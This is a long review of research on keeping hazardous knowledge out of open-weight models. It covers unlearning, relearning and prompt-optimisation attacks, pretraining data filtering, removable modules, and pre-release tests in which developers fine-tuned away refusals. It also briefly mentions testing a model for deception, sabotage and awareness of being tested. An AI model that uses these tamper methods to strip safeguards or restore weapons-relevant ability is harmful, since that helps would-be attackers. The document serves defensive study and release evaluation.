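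A toy experiment suggests why retraining can restore unlearned knowledge. Researchers taught a model lists of first names in which "Anthony" and "Mark" appeared together, then made it unlearn the lists. Next, they retrained it on text that stopped at "Anthony" and never mentioned "Mark". When the pair had appeared seven times in each list, the retrained model produced it in every test. With three appearances it did so in 23 per cent of tests, and with one it never did. Unlearning had made both names less likely but left the link between them, so retraining on "Anthony" also restored "Mark".

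*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) gives a different account of which harmless text restores removed knowledge. It finds that sharing a subject with the forget set plays only a limited role, and that having similar sentence structure matters more. Varying the sentence structure of the forget set suppressed this kind of relearning. This helps honest users who fine-tune a model on unrelated work, but it doesn't help much against someone who holds the weights and has the forgotten material.

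### How these tests can mislead

Some apparent failures of unlearning may come from the tests. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, show that an evaluation can teach a model the information it is meant to test for. They fine-tuned a model on questions about some of the fictitious authors in TOFU, a popular unlearning dataset. The model was released before TOFU was created, so it could not have already known anything about these people. After fine-tuning, it did significantly better on questions it hadn't seen, evidently because the training questions contained patterns that helped it answer the rest.

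A prompt can carry answers too. In an earlier study, Łucki and others had used an optimised string of 100 tokens to raise an unlearned model's score on WMDP-Bio to nearly 55 per cent. The model had a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so the string could hold

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

Specifying the right option for 55 per cent of some 1,300 questions, at two bits each, takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. This is only a limit on what the string could contain, but Feng and colleagues also demonstrated the danger in practice by optimising a prompt on a version of a small model that had memorised the test. The prompt then raised the ordinary version's score from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent.

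Test results also depend on the answer format. With one attack prompt, Feng and colleagues found that an unlearned model scored 53.9 per cent when they took the answer letter to which it gave the highest probability, but 26.3 per cent when it had to write the answer out. An evaluator would conclude from the first score that unlearning had failed, but from the second that it had worked. Retraining also tends to need fewer examples when its format matches the one used for unlearning, so an evaluator who picks the wrong format may miss knowledge that is still there. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) compared twelve methods and found that multiple-choice scores often overstate the success of unlearning.

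Deeb and Roger's main result holds despite these warnings. A model seems unlikely to learn the dates of some historical events from the dates of others, and the birthday control showed no such leak. Their evidence on WMDP is somewhat weaker, because real biology questions are never fully independent and there was no comparable model that had never learned the subject. That evidence also consists of multiple-choice scores. Hu and colleagues' graded answers partly address this limitation, though the grader was an AI.

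### Copying the model into a fresh network

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) report the strongest positive result in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They started with an ideal case, training a small model that knew English and Korean to imitate another that knew only English, until the two gave almost identical outputs on text in both languages. When they then retrained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A network that started from random weights and learned to imitate the same outputs had no such advantage. A model's weights can therefore still hold knowledge that no longer shows in its behaviour.

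Lee and colleagues turned this into a method. They apply ordinary unlearning to a model, which suppresses its knowledge of a subject, and then distil that model into a new network. The new network learns from the suppressed model's outputs and mostly does not acquire the suppressed knowledge.

Since training a new network from scratch is expensive, they also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, sets the weights to

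θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets its strength and α sets how much of the old model to destroy. The damaged model then learns to imitate the suppressed one. A larger α gives more resistance to relearning but takes more training to repair.

They tested this by trying to remove Korean from a model with 100 million weights, and multiplication and division from one with 300 million. At UNDO's strongest setting, the treated models resisted relearning about as well as models trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. UNDO used 60 to 80 per cent as much computing as training from scratch and needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data. The relearning attacks ran for up to 500 steps, and at each point they counted the attacker's best result.

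UNDO worked less well on hazardous knowledge. With Gemma 2, a model of 2 billion weights, it made WMDP knowledge harder to relearn than ordinary unlearning did, but the model's general-knowledge score fell from 55 to 49 per cent. The score fell to 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing, at the noise level that had worked well in the smaller experiments. The balance between forgetting and general ability was about the same as with other methods. Lee and colleagues blame insufficient repair. They used 300 million tokens, or 0.015 per cent of Gemma's original training data, whereas the Korean experiment had needed about 35 per cent. The same share for Gemma would be 700 billion tokens, over 2,000 times what they used.

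A large developer could afford that, and many already distil large models into smaller ones, so unlearning the large model first would add little cost. But the method loses much of the appeal of unlearning, which was that a developer could fix a finished model cheaply. The models tested were also too small to show that it will work on one with hundreds of billions of weights.

### Results from 2026

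*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) is the most direct recent test of unlearning for open-weight release. It tested methods for editing a finished model against three requirements: the edit had to remove the chosen ability, withstand tampering and leave neighbouring abilities alone. The experiments used harmless stand-ins, such as geography, film directors and the programming language Perl, on models with up to 8 billion weights. No method met all three requirements.

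Two of their models refused all 159 direct questions about geography. When the researchers instead offered possible answers supplied by a much weaker model and asked whether each was correct, the two models picked the true answer 90.8 per cent of the time when it was among them, against 96.2 per cent for the unmodified model. The two models therefore still recognised the facts, although the weaker model could have found about as many of the answers by itself.

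Applying RMU to all 36 layers of a model to remove its Perl ability made its programming ability collapse suddenly. In one run, the share of problems solved fell from 45.5 to 11.4 per cent within six training steps. Such a rapid fall makes it hard to stop training before other abilities suffer. Changing a single layer produced a gradual decline, and all five attempts removed the target amount of Perl ability without excessive damage elsewhere. But training on eight examples was then enough to restore at least half of what each model had lost.

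The experiments also showed that rounding can distort the results. Developers usually publish weights at lower precision than they use in training, and saving them this way erases very small changes. In some runs, the lower-precision weights showed between a seventh and a half of the unlearning effect measured during training. Rounding also erased most of the gains from the gentlest attacks, but not the gains from stronger ones.

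Other work reports progress. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports lower accuracy on WMDP and on Deeb and Roger's historical dates after relearning, with general knowledge preserved. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), retraining on 60 examples brought an ordinary unlearned model to 63 per cent on WMDP-Bio and a specially prepared one to 36 per cent. These are real gains against the attacks tested, but outside researchers still need to search for attacks that succeed, as they did with earlier defences. Such searches matter because Rosati and colleagues, who designed SpecDef, found that none of the well-known unlearning methods they tried prevented relearning once they had searched widely enough for the attacker's best settings. Casper and colleagues put the typical failure point at dozens of training steps.

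Removing knowledge after training may work less well in larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that RMU weakened faster than filtering as models grew. At 1.8 billion weights, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to undo the strongest filter as to undo RMU. Some researchers therefore intervene earlier. *DETER* (2026) suppresses a subject during pretraining, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes ways of steering it into chosen weights that the developer can later delete.

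*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can contain no information about the right answers and still learn them almost at once. In the paper's example, a network's last layer gives the same output for every question, so its answers reveal nothing, but the layers underneath still sort the questions into useful categories. One training step restores the ability, provided the attacker supplies the right answers. Removal therefore matters most when the missing knowledge is a long list of facts that the attacker cannot easily find, and much less when it is a skill that a few examples can teach.

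### What an unlearning claim should show

Proud and Fram's criterion is a good starting point for a release decision. Let θ be the unlearned weights. For every attack a within a stated budget and every question format f, they require

score_f(a(θ)) ≤ τ

at the precision people will actually use, while the loss of ordinary ability stays below a limit ε. The worst result decides whether the model passes. The developer has to choose the budget and defend it. A sensible one would reach the ceiling on recovery cost, which is usually the cost of adapting another available model.

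For factual knowledge, the evidence should include Deeb and Roger's test, with a control model that never learned the subject, to distinguish recovering removed knowledge from teaching it anew. A model pretrained on filtered data could serve as that control. Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose how much information an attack was allowed to add and report results across several answer formats. For skills, the developer should measure finished work, as Proud and Fram did by running the Perl programs, and report how many examples and how much computation it takes to restore the skill.

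Outside testers should run these attacks on the exact file the developer plans to publish and check neighbouring subjects such as virology, where unlearning is likely to hurt honest users most. No method that edits a finished model has yet met this standard for hazardous knowledge, and distillation has come close only on small models and artificial tasks. A developer can still use unlearning to make casual misuse harder, but for now, when deciding whether to publish, it should assume the knowledge is still in the weights.

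## Experiments on leaving knowledge out of the training data

Nobody can yet reliably remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, so some researchers and developers delete text on dangerous subjects from the training data before pretraining. If this works, someone who has the weights and wants help with one of those subjects has to teach it to the model or find another way around the gap.

Filtering is expensive to study because a fair test requires training at least two models from scratch, one on the filtered data and one on all the data. Large companies can afford this but rarely publish the details. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI calls them "incredibly secretive" about their training. For example, OpenAI has disclosed that it filtered the data for gpt-oss, but not how much text it removed.

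### Deep Ignorance

EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford ran the most detailed public test. O'Brien and colleagues, who presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, trained several language models that differed only in their data. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens, with extra instructional and specialist text in the last 50 billion. The researchers tried to leave out the kind of biology that WMDP-Bio tests.

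Their filter had two stages. The first checked each document against a list of about 6,000 terms that seldom appear outside the subject. More than 90 per cent of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept, which took almost no computing. In the second stage, a small language model trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples judged the rest. It should let through a leaflet about covering your mouth when you cough, for example, even if the leaflet contains some of the listed terms. Running both stages on all the data added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

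The researchers compared two versions of the filter. The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and deleted every document with two or more listed terms. This removed about 8 per cent of documents in the main phase of training and 9 per cent in the final phase. The "weak" filter did the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, where it deleted only 5 per cent. It replaced those documents with others the classifier had approved, so that the model would still learn plenty of ordinary science.

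They also had to fix the test, because someone who always picked the longest answer would score 46 per cent on WMDP-Bio without knowing any biology. One stricter version leaves out the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. Another makes the model rate each answer separately, so that it cannot compare them. Guessing scores 25 per cent on both versions.

| Model | Biology, stricter multiple choice | Biology, answers rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
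|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |

When the models rated each answer separately, the strong filter reduced the score to chance. On the multiple-choice questions, both filtered models still scored clearly above chance. General ability barely changed, even though the strong filter removed a lot of harmless text.

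These were weak models by current standards. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50 per cent on the ordinary WMDP-Bio questions, and they did not train any of the models to hold conversations or act as agents. There was therefore less to remove than in a leading open-weight model.

### What 10,000 steps of resistance is worth

O'Brien and colleagues then tested whether someone who has the weights could restore the missing knowledge. They fine-tuned the models on specialist biology papers for up to 10,000 steps. All the scores rose, but the filtered models stayed noticeably below the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a finished model's processing of chosen topics, failed after a small amount of the same training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text also undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. A company that adapts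 a filtered model to its own work is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

Manipulating the filtered models' internal activations worked better than other kinds of tampering, but it raised only their multiple-choice scores, not their scores when they rated each answer separately. The researchers suspect that it made the models better at guessing without adding any knowledge of biology.

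The fine-tuning used 305 million tokens in all. As a share of the original training, this was

305 million / 550 billion ≈ 0.055%

or about one token for every 1,800 that the model had already learned from. The work took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, take that time to cover four runs and price a single run at about $50. If it described only one run, the price would be about $170, close to the $200 that the forum post on tamper resistance estimated. Either way, the computing is cheap. Maiwald and colleagues also write that this much training recovered the lost performance, whereas the original results show only a partial recovery. How much a full recovery would cost is unknown.

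O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing power is no real obstacle, since anyone who can run 100 training steps can almost certainly run thousands. They think suitable data is a likelier obstacle. The WMDP datasets and test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and the researchers infer from this that good training material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time. Material on real weapons might be even harder to assemble than a harmless substitute.

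This argument is reasonable, but the $200,000 figure supports it only loosely. Part of that money paid for test questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and the first person to collect the data can share it with others. On the other hand, an attacker who knows little biology may be unable to tell good material from bad, and money alone may not fix that. The researchers say that nobody understands how the effort of building such a dataset relates to how well it works. They published their models but withheld the text they had filtered out.

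EleutherAI distinguishes resistance from robustness in its summary of the work. It expects that enough good data will defeat the filter, but hopes the filter will hold against people who have little of it.

### When the user supplies the missing text

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it if it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new multiple-choice questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did little better than guessing in the closed-book version, but almost as well as the unfiltered model in the open-book version, where the prompt contained the summary.

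Circuit breaking helped because it interfered with the models' use of biological information from any source. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking mostly failed the open-book test as well. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers first fine-tuned the models and then supplied the text, because fine-tuning disabled the circuit breaking and the prompt contained the information that filtering had kept out of the training data.

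The paper plays down this weakness in a footnote, arguing that the model adds little because a person who can find the right document can read it themselves. That is fair when the text contains the answer, but less convincing when the reader can't understand the document, or needs to combine several and work out what to do next.

The team also tried to teach a model false biology rather than just leave it ignorant. They had another AI system rewrite the specialist papers to include errors, then mixed the results into the final phase of training. This gave no clear advantage over filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' biology scores. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

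### Facts and tendencies

Two other teams had filtered toxic and other harmful text out of pretraining data, with much less encouraging results. After safety training, their filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than unfiltered ones. The teams suggested that a model may need to see bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. When O'Brien and colleagues tested one team's models, they found that filtering did not consistently help them withstand fine-tuning either.

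O'Brien and colleagues think this applies only to tendencies, such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests. A model needs no specialist facts to insult someone, and it can learn how from novels, arguments and ordinary conversation. A technical fact is more precise and may appear in only a small fraction of the documents, so a developer has a realistic chance of removing every source. The researchers present this as speculation, but it fits the results so far.

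If they are right, filtering works against only some of the harms people worry about with open weights. It might keep a model from learning the details of how to alter a pathogen, but not from learning the ordinary writing skills that scam emails and harassment require.

### Anthropic's experiment and newer filters

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report a similar experiment at Anthropic, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering reduced a model's WMDP score from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Since guessing scores 25 per cent, they describe this as a loss of a third:

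(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

By the same measure, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing on the multiple-choice questions, and 84 per cent when the models rated answers separately. This comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and questions. Anthropic's filter did not significantly harm general knowledge, programming or ordinary chemistry and biology.

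Chen and colleagues' results suggest that a filter can't be judged reliably without training a model on the filtered data. They compared several ways of recognising harmful documents. The most accurate on their test documents was a large model with written instructions, but it was too expensive to run on all the data. They therefore had a cheaper classifier pick out suspicious documents and the large model check them. The model they trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. An AI had written the test documents, and the researchers suspect that the filter failed because real web pages were too different from them.

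The study supports the claim that a developer can remove a subject selectively, but it leaves fine-tuning to future work and so offers no evidence about what a determined holder of the weights could recover.

Later work has tried to make filters more precise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. This reduced medical ability as much as deleting documents did, with less harm to other abilities. In the largest models, it slowed the learning of medicine 7,000-fold, measured in compute. That figure describes how little the models learned from the remaining text, not how much compute someone with the weights and medical text would need to teach them medicine.

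*DETER* combines filtering with active suppression. Some pretraining steps push the model away from correct predictions on the unwanted subject, while the rest train it normally on the filtered data. A model with a billion weights trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. This could matter a great deal if attackers are limited by data and independent tests confirm the result.

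### Confining knowledge to parts that a developer can delete

Filters miss some dangerous documents and remove some harmless ones. According to *Beyond Data Filtering*, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* found 98 per cent of the documents it was looking for, but 56 of every 100 that it flagged were harmless. Requiring more certainty before flagging a document would spare more of the harmless ones but let more dangerous ones through. Each missed document then trains the whole model on something the developer wanted to leave out.

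A method called gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, deals with this differently. The developer trains on everything but steers what the model learns about a chosen subject into a reserved set of weights, then deletes those weights before release. *Beyond Data Filtering* presents a version called selective gradient masking, which treats the training text in three ways:

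- Text that a classifier confidently labels as dangerous changes only the reserved weights.
- Text that it confidently labels as harmless passes through the model with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- Uncertain text changes all the weights.

The original method also blocked the learning signal as it passed back through the network, which disturbed the training of other weights and still let some dangerous knowledge reach them. The newer version calculates the signal as usual, then cancels the changes to the protected weights.

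This helps with labelling errors because the reserved weights become specialised. Once they hold most of the model's knowledge of biology, for example, training on an unlabelled biology article also changes mainly those weights. Deleting them therefore also removes much of what the model learned from articles the classifier missed.

The researchers tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights that they had trained on Wikipedia. Their method removed more biology than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge, but it slowed general learning by 6 per cent. The removal was about as hard to undo as filtering. Bringing the model back to the unfiltered level took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning on biology after their method, 85 or 92 million after filtering, depending on how strict the filter was, and 13 million after the unlearning method RMU.

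Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, give each subject its own removable module. In each layer of their network, the output is

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

where E₁ is the main part of the layer, which is always on, and the others are small modules for subjects such as virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Each m is 1 if the developer switches that module on and 0 otherwise. One training run can therefore produce a full version for trusted users and restricted versions for everyone else. Doing this by filtering would require a separate run for each version.

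A company that serves its own models only needs to switch a module off, but a developer releasing open weights would have to delete it, because anyone with the weights could switch it back on.

Roland and colleagues measure how much a model can still do on a removed subject by finding the point in an ordinary model's training when it predicted text on that subject about as well. When they labelled only half of the training data, that point was 60 per cent of the way through training for their method and 85 per cent for filtering. Their method therefore removed more, but it still left much of the model's ability to predict such text. Some of that ability comes from general knowledge of language, which no method should remove. With full labels, their method closely matched filtering on models with between 50 million and 5 billion weights, and both removed relatively more as the models grew.

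They also found that deleted modules were hard to replace, but their attack used only about half a million tokens, a six-hundredth of the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*. They expect a larger attack to succeed at least partly. They did not test how later stages, such as safety training, affect the separation. Separating abilities into modules also doesn't help if a dangerous ability and a useful one are largely the same.

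### Filtering in protein and genome models

Biologists also use models that learn from proteins or DNA instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which scientists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns by filling in hidden letters, and it can help predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and some leave data on viruses out of the training data to make the model less useful for designing dangerous viruses.

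Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute, tested this safeguard in October 2026. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, some on a large collection of proteins and others on the same collection with various groups of viral proteins removed. They then fine-tuned some of the filtered models on the proteins they had removed.

The filter hardly changed prediction of non-viral proteins but made prediction of viral ones worse, and the difference grew with the size of the model. The researchers also compared each model's predictions about mutations with laboratory results, using a score where 1 means that the two rank the mutations in the same order. Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the viral score by 0.196 without the filter but by only 0.071 with it. The non-viral score rose by about 0.23 with or without the filter.

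The loss was uneven, though, so the average overstates how much leaving out viral proteins reduced performance on some kinds of virus. In the largest model, retroviruses accounted for more than three-quarters of the decline in predicting viral proteins, and some other families showed almost no decline on the mutation test.

Fine-tuning restored average performance at every model size. The table shows how much computing this took for the task of predicting hidden letters, where one exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations. Costs for the two smaller models are based on the price of chip time that the researchers used for the largest.

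| Weights | Computing to match the unfiltered model | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 |

Larger models learned more from each step, but the filter had left them further behind, so they needed more training to catch up. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. If the cost grew only in proportion to size, restoring the missing knowledge to a model 100 times as large as their biggest would cost about $5,000 to $8,000, which would stop some people but not a well-funded group. The cost might grow faster, as it did between the two smaller models in the table.

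This result may be compatible with *Deep Ignorance*, because the language models might also have recovered fully if the attack had gone on. By a standard rule of thumb, six calculations per weight for each token, that attack used about 13 exaFLOPs, slightly less than the smallest estimate for the largest protein model. The protein models, however, recovered on up to 1.4 billion tokens, equivalent to 0.44 per cent of their original training data and eight times the share in *Deep Ignorance*. An attack on the language models with the same share would use about 2.4 billion tokens of specialist text, far more than O'Brien and colleagues used.

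The attackers in the protein study also had better data, because they fine-tuned on the same proteins that the filter had removed. The attackers in *Deep Ignorance* had about 24,000 papers on the subject, while the strong filter had deleted more than 8 per cent of a collection of over 400 million documents. Maiwald and colleagues did not count what it would take to find the data because most of the relevant proteins are public, and they warn that this may not be true of other subjects. A filter gives little protection if anyone can download what it removed, but it could give much more if the missing facts were secret, scattered across many sources or hard for a non-expert to recognise.

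For this reason, they suggest controlling access to dangerous biological data as well as to models. One result supports the idea. Removing some groups of viruses from the training data mostly affected predictions about those groups, so restricting a small amount of data might limit one ability without weakening the rest. But access controls work best on unpublished data, and they cannot recall existing copies.

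The evidence on genome models is weaker. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers of Evo 2, which learns from DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (humans, other animals, plants and related organisms). Black and colleagues later fine-tuned the model on some of the missing genomes and improved several of the abilities that the developers had hoped to limit. The protein study had an unfiltered counterpart for every filtered model, but nobody trained one for Evo 2, so it is impossible to tell how much of the original loss the fine-tuning restored.

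### Missing facts and the ability to replace them

By autumn 2026, O'Brien had grown less optimistic about filtering training data, his own method. He wrote that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune the model on the missing information or supply it in the prompt. His paper had reported both weaknesses, but he thought the research had focused too much on showing what filtering could do and too little on testing attacks against it. He worried that companies would treat filtering as a complete solution, though one reader replied that open-weight developers had said little about filtering.

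He also withdrew the footnote's argument that people could read the documents themselves. In 2025 he had been thinking of chatbots that answer questions. A year later, although he could write code himself, he gained a great deal from AI agents that ran his experiments around the clock. Similarly, someone who already has the right papers might gain a lot from a model that can read them, plan the work and find out why an attempt failed. He now wants developers to invest in methods that stop a model from learning dangerous material and from reasoning about it when a user supplies it. He expects this to be very hard.

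Other critics doubt that leaving knowledge out of the training data will keep working as models improve. A model trained on nothing about explosives still learns from ordinary chemistry why some reactions release energy quickly. If it reasons well enough, it might reconstruct what the developer left out, and the only sure way to prevent this would be to weaken its knowledge of chemistry or its reasoning.

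An Anthropic employee who works on preventing misuse has given similar reasons for the company's decision not to rely on data filtering to guard against chemical and biological weapons. The employee said that removing only the most specific information had little effect, and that removing enough to matter would probably have cut much useful biology and chemistry. The employee also expected filtering to become less effective as models did more of their own research. Anthropic has not published the experiments, so outsiders cannot check how well the filters were built. The decision also concerned models that Anthropic serves itself and protects in other ways. A developer that publishes weights has fewer other protections, so it might reasonably accept a larger loss of scientific ability.

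There are some answers to the reconstruction objection. The models in *Deep Ignorance* kept most of their general knowledge and still lost much of the specialist material. Much of that material also consists of experimental results that general theory does not always predict, such as which of several plausible changes worked. A model could suggest possibilities, but somebody would have to test them in a laboratory.

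Filtering has also had a greater effect on larger models in experiments on medicine, on viral proteins and on a group of subjects that included cybersecurity and nuclear physics, even though larger models might be expected to fill more of the gaps. These experiments mostly measured how well a model predicts the next piece of text or a hidden part of a protein. The models could not reason at length, search for sources or run tests, so the results provide little evidence about the models that worry the critics.

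The protein study gives a small example of reconstruction, in which data that the filter allowed restored part of what it was meant to remove. When Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered model to predict mutations using only non-viral examples, its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63 per cent of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before such training. After training on the same examples, the unfiltered model scored 0.091 higher than the filtered one, so the filter still made a difference.

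A developer who releases a model's weights hands over more than knowledge. The holder also gets the ability to use documents the model has never seen, to learn a new subject from a fairly small amount of text, and to work out some of what is missing. Filtering removes stored facts but mostly leaves these abilities intact, because they also make the model useful. The value of filtering depends on how hard it is for the holder to obtain and use the missing material, and on whether another developer has published a comparable unfiltered model.

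A low score on closed-book questions shows only that whoever holds the model will have to supply the missing knowledge. A developer who filters a subject out of the training data should therefore test the model by fine-tuning it on that subject, giving it the relevant papers and a search tool, and measuring how much further a person gets with its help.

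## Tests that compare a planned release with what already exists

Some developers of open-weight models now assume that someone who downloads the weights will remove the safeguards. Before a release, they remove the safeguards themselves, measure what the model can do and compare it with what people can already get elsewhere. OpenAI published the first large test of this kind in August 2025, and Thinking Machines followed with a less detailed one in July 2026. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI instead cut hacking material out of a model's training and measured the difference this made.

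### Marginal risk

The usual source for this kind of comparison is Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They define marginal risk as the extra risk of deliberate misuse that open models bring, beyond the risk from closed models or older technology such as web search. If H stands for expected harm, the idea is

marginal risk = H(with the release) − H(without it)

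Nobody can calculate H for most kinds of misuse, so Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk.
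6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six could still be right, but none showed on its own that open models had increased the risk to society.

In their first worked example, they judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws automatically, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models to find the flaws first. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and they were judging the models of early 2024, so this result is weak evidence about current ones. In their second example, they judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made these much easier for non-experts to produce, the images had already harmed people, and the models could run on a phone.

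The result depends heavily on whether a developer compares the release with no release at all or with serving the same model from its own machines. In the second case, the developer should count only the protection that its filters and monitoring actually provide, since people get around those too. Kapoor and colleagues also say that their framework cannot settle a release decision, because it does not weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen dangers.

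### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the version the developer ships, although a determined attacker will modify it. Before the company released gpt-oss-120b, they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

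The test is demanding because it assumes an adversary with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, though without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

The first step was to train the model to stop refusing, which cut its refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero while maintaining its general ability. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the shipped model scored zero because it declined to answer. After further training in biology, the final fine-tuned model scored above OpenAI's approximate baseline for human experts.

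For biology, the researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on specialist tasks, with access to a web browser. They compared the trained model with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. They used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what someone might extract from a closed model by manipulating it or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts.

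| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten practical knowledge | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long-form questions about biological threats | Lower | Level with all three, within the margin of error |
| Troubleshooting experiments | Lower | Clearly higher |

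On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the altered model did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

Training gpt-oss for cybersecurity hardly helped. The researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. The score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts on their own machines, but would probably be detected if they tried it on someone else's.

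OpenAI considered the release acceptable in both absolute and relative terms. The altered gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. For biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. OpenAI also judged that the release might add a little to the biological ability of open models but would not advance it substantially.

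The comparison could overstate or understate what the release adds. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same training, so those models' worst-case ability may be higher than the results suggest, in which case the release would add less. But an outsider might find better data or a better method than OpenAI's staff did, and gpt-oss could then do more than they measured. For example, Wallace and colleagues suggest that further pretraining on the documents that had been filtered out might add knowledge that reinforcement learning did not.

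These results are for models from mid-2025. About a year later, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack in tests by government institutes, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The simulations may have differed in difficulty, but a developer could no longer assume that an open model would fail such a test.

Wallace and colleagues also reported on OpenAI's data filtering, which had removed harmful text and cut several biology datasets by about half. To measure the effect of the cut, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. After the same training against refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so the cut seemed to have had little effect.

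This is weaker evidence about filtering than *Deep Ignorance* provides, because o4-mini and gpt-oss differed in more than their data. Halving a dataset also leaves the other half to learn from. Wallace and colleagues suggest that if removing the text lowered gpt-oss's performance so little, an attacker who trained it on more biology might not quickly gain much either.

### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

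In July 2026 Thinking Machines published Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion weights that accepts text, images and audio. The company concluded that Inkling was not the most capable model available, so it mainly assessed whether the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. A model can increase harm without being the most capable, so Thinking Machines was right to also consider whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of adapting it, might make an existing harmful ability easier to use.

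The company's internal tests of Inkling covered weapons and offensive hacking, including whether the model could apply its knowledge in realistic settings. They also covered general misuse and pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in 17 languages. Inkling's results were similar to those of other open models.

Four outside organisations tested the model before its release. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules on misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including about self-harm and eating disorders. FAR.AI, which built the Safety Gap Toolkit, tried to bring out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research tested for deception, sabotage and signs that the model could detect that it was being tested.

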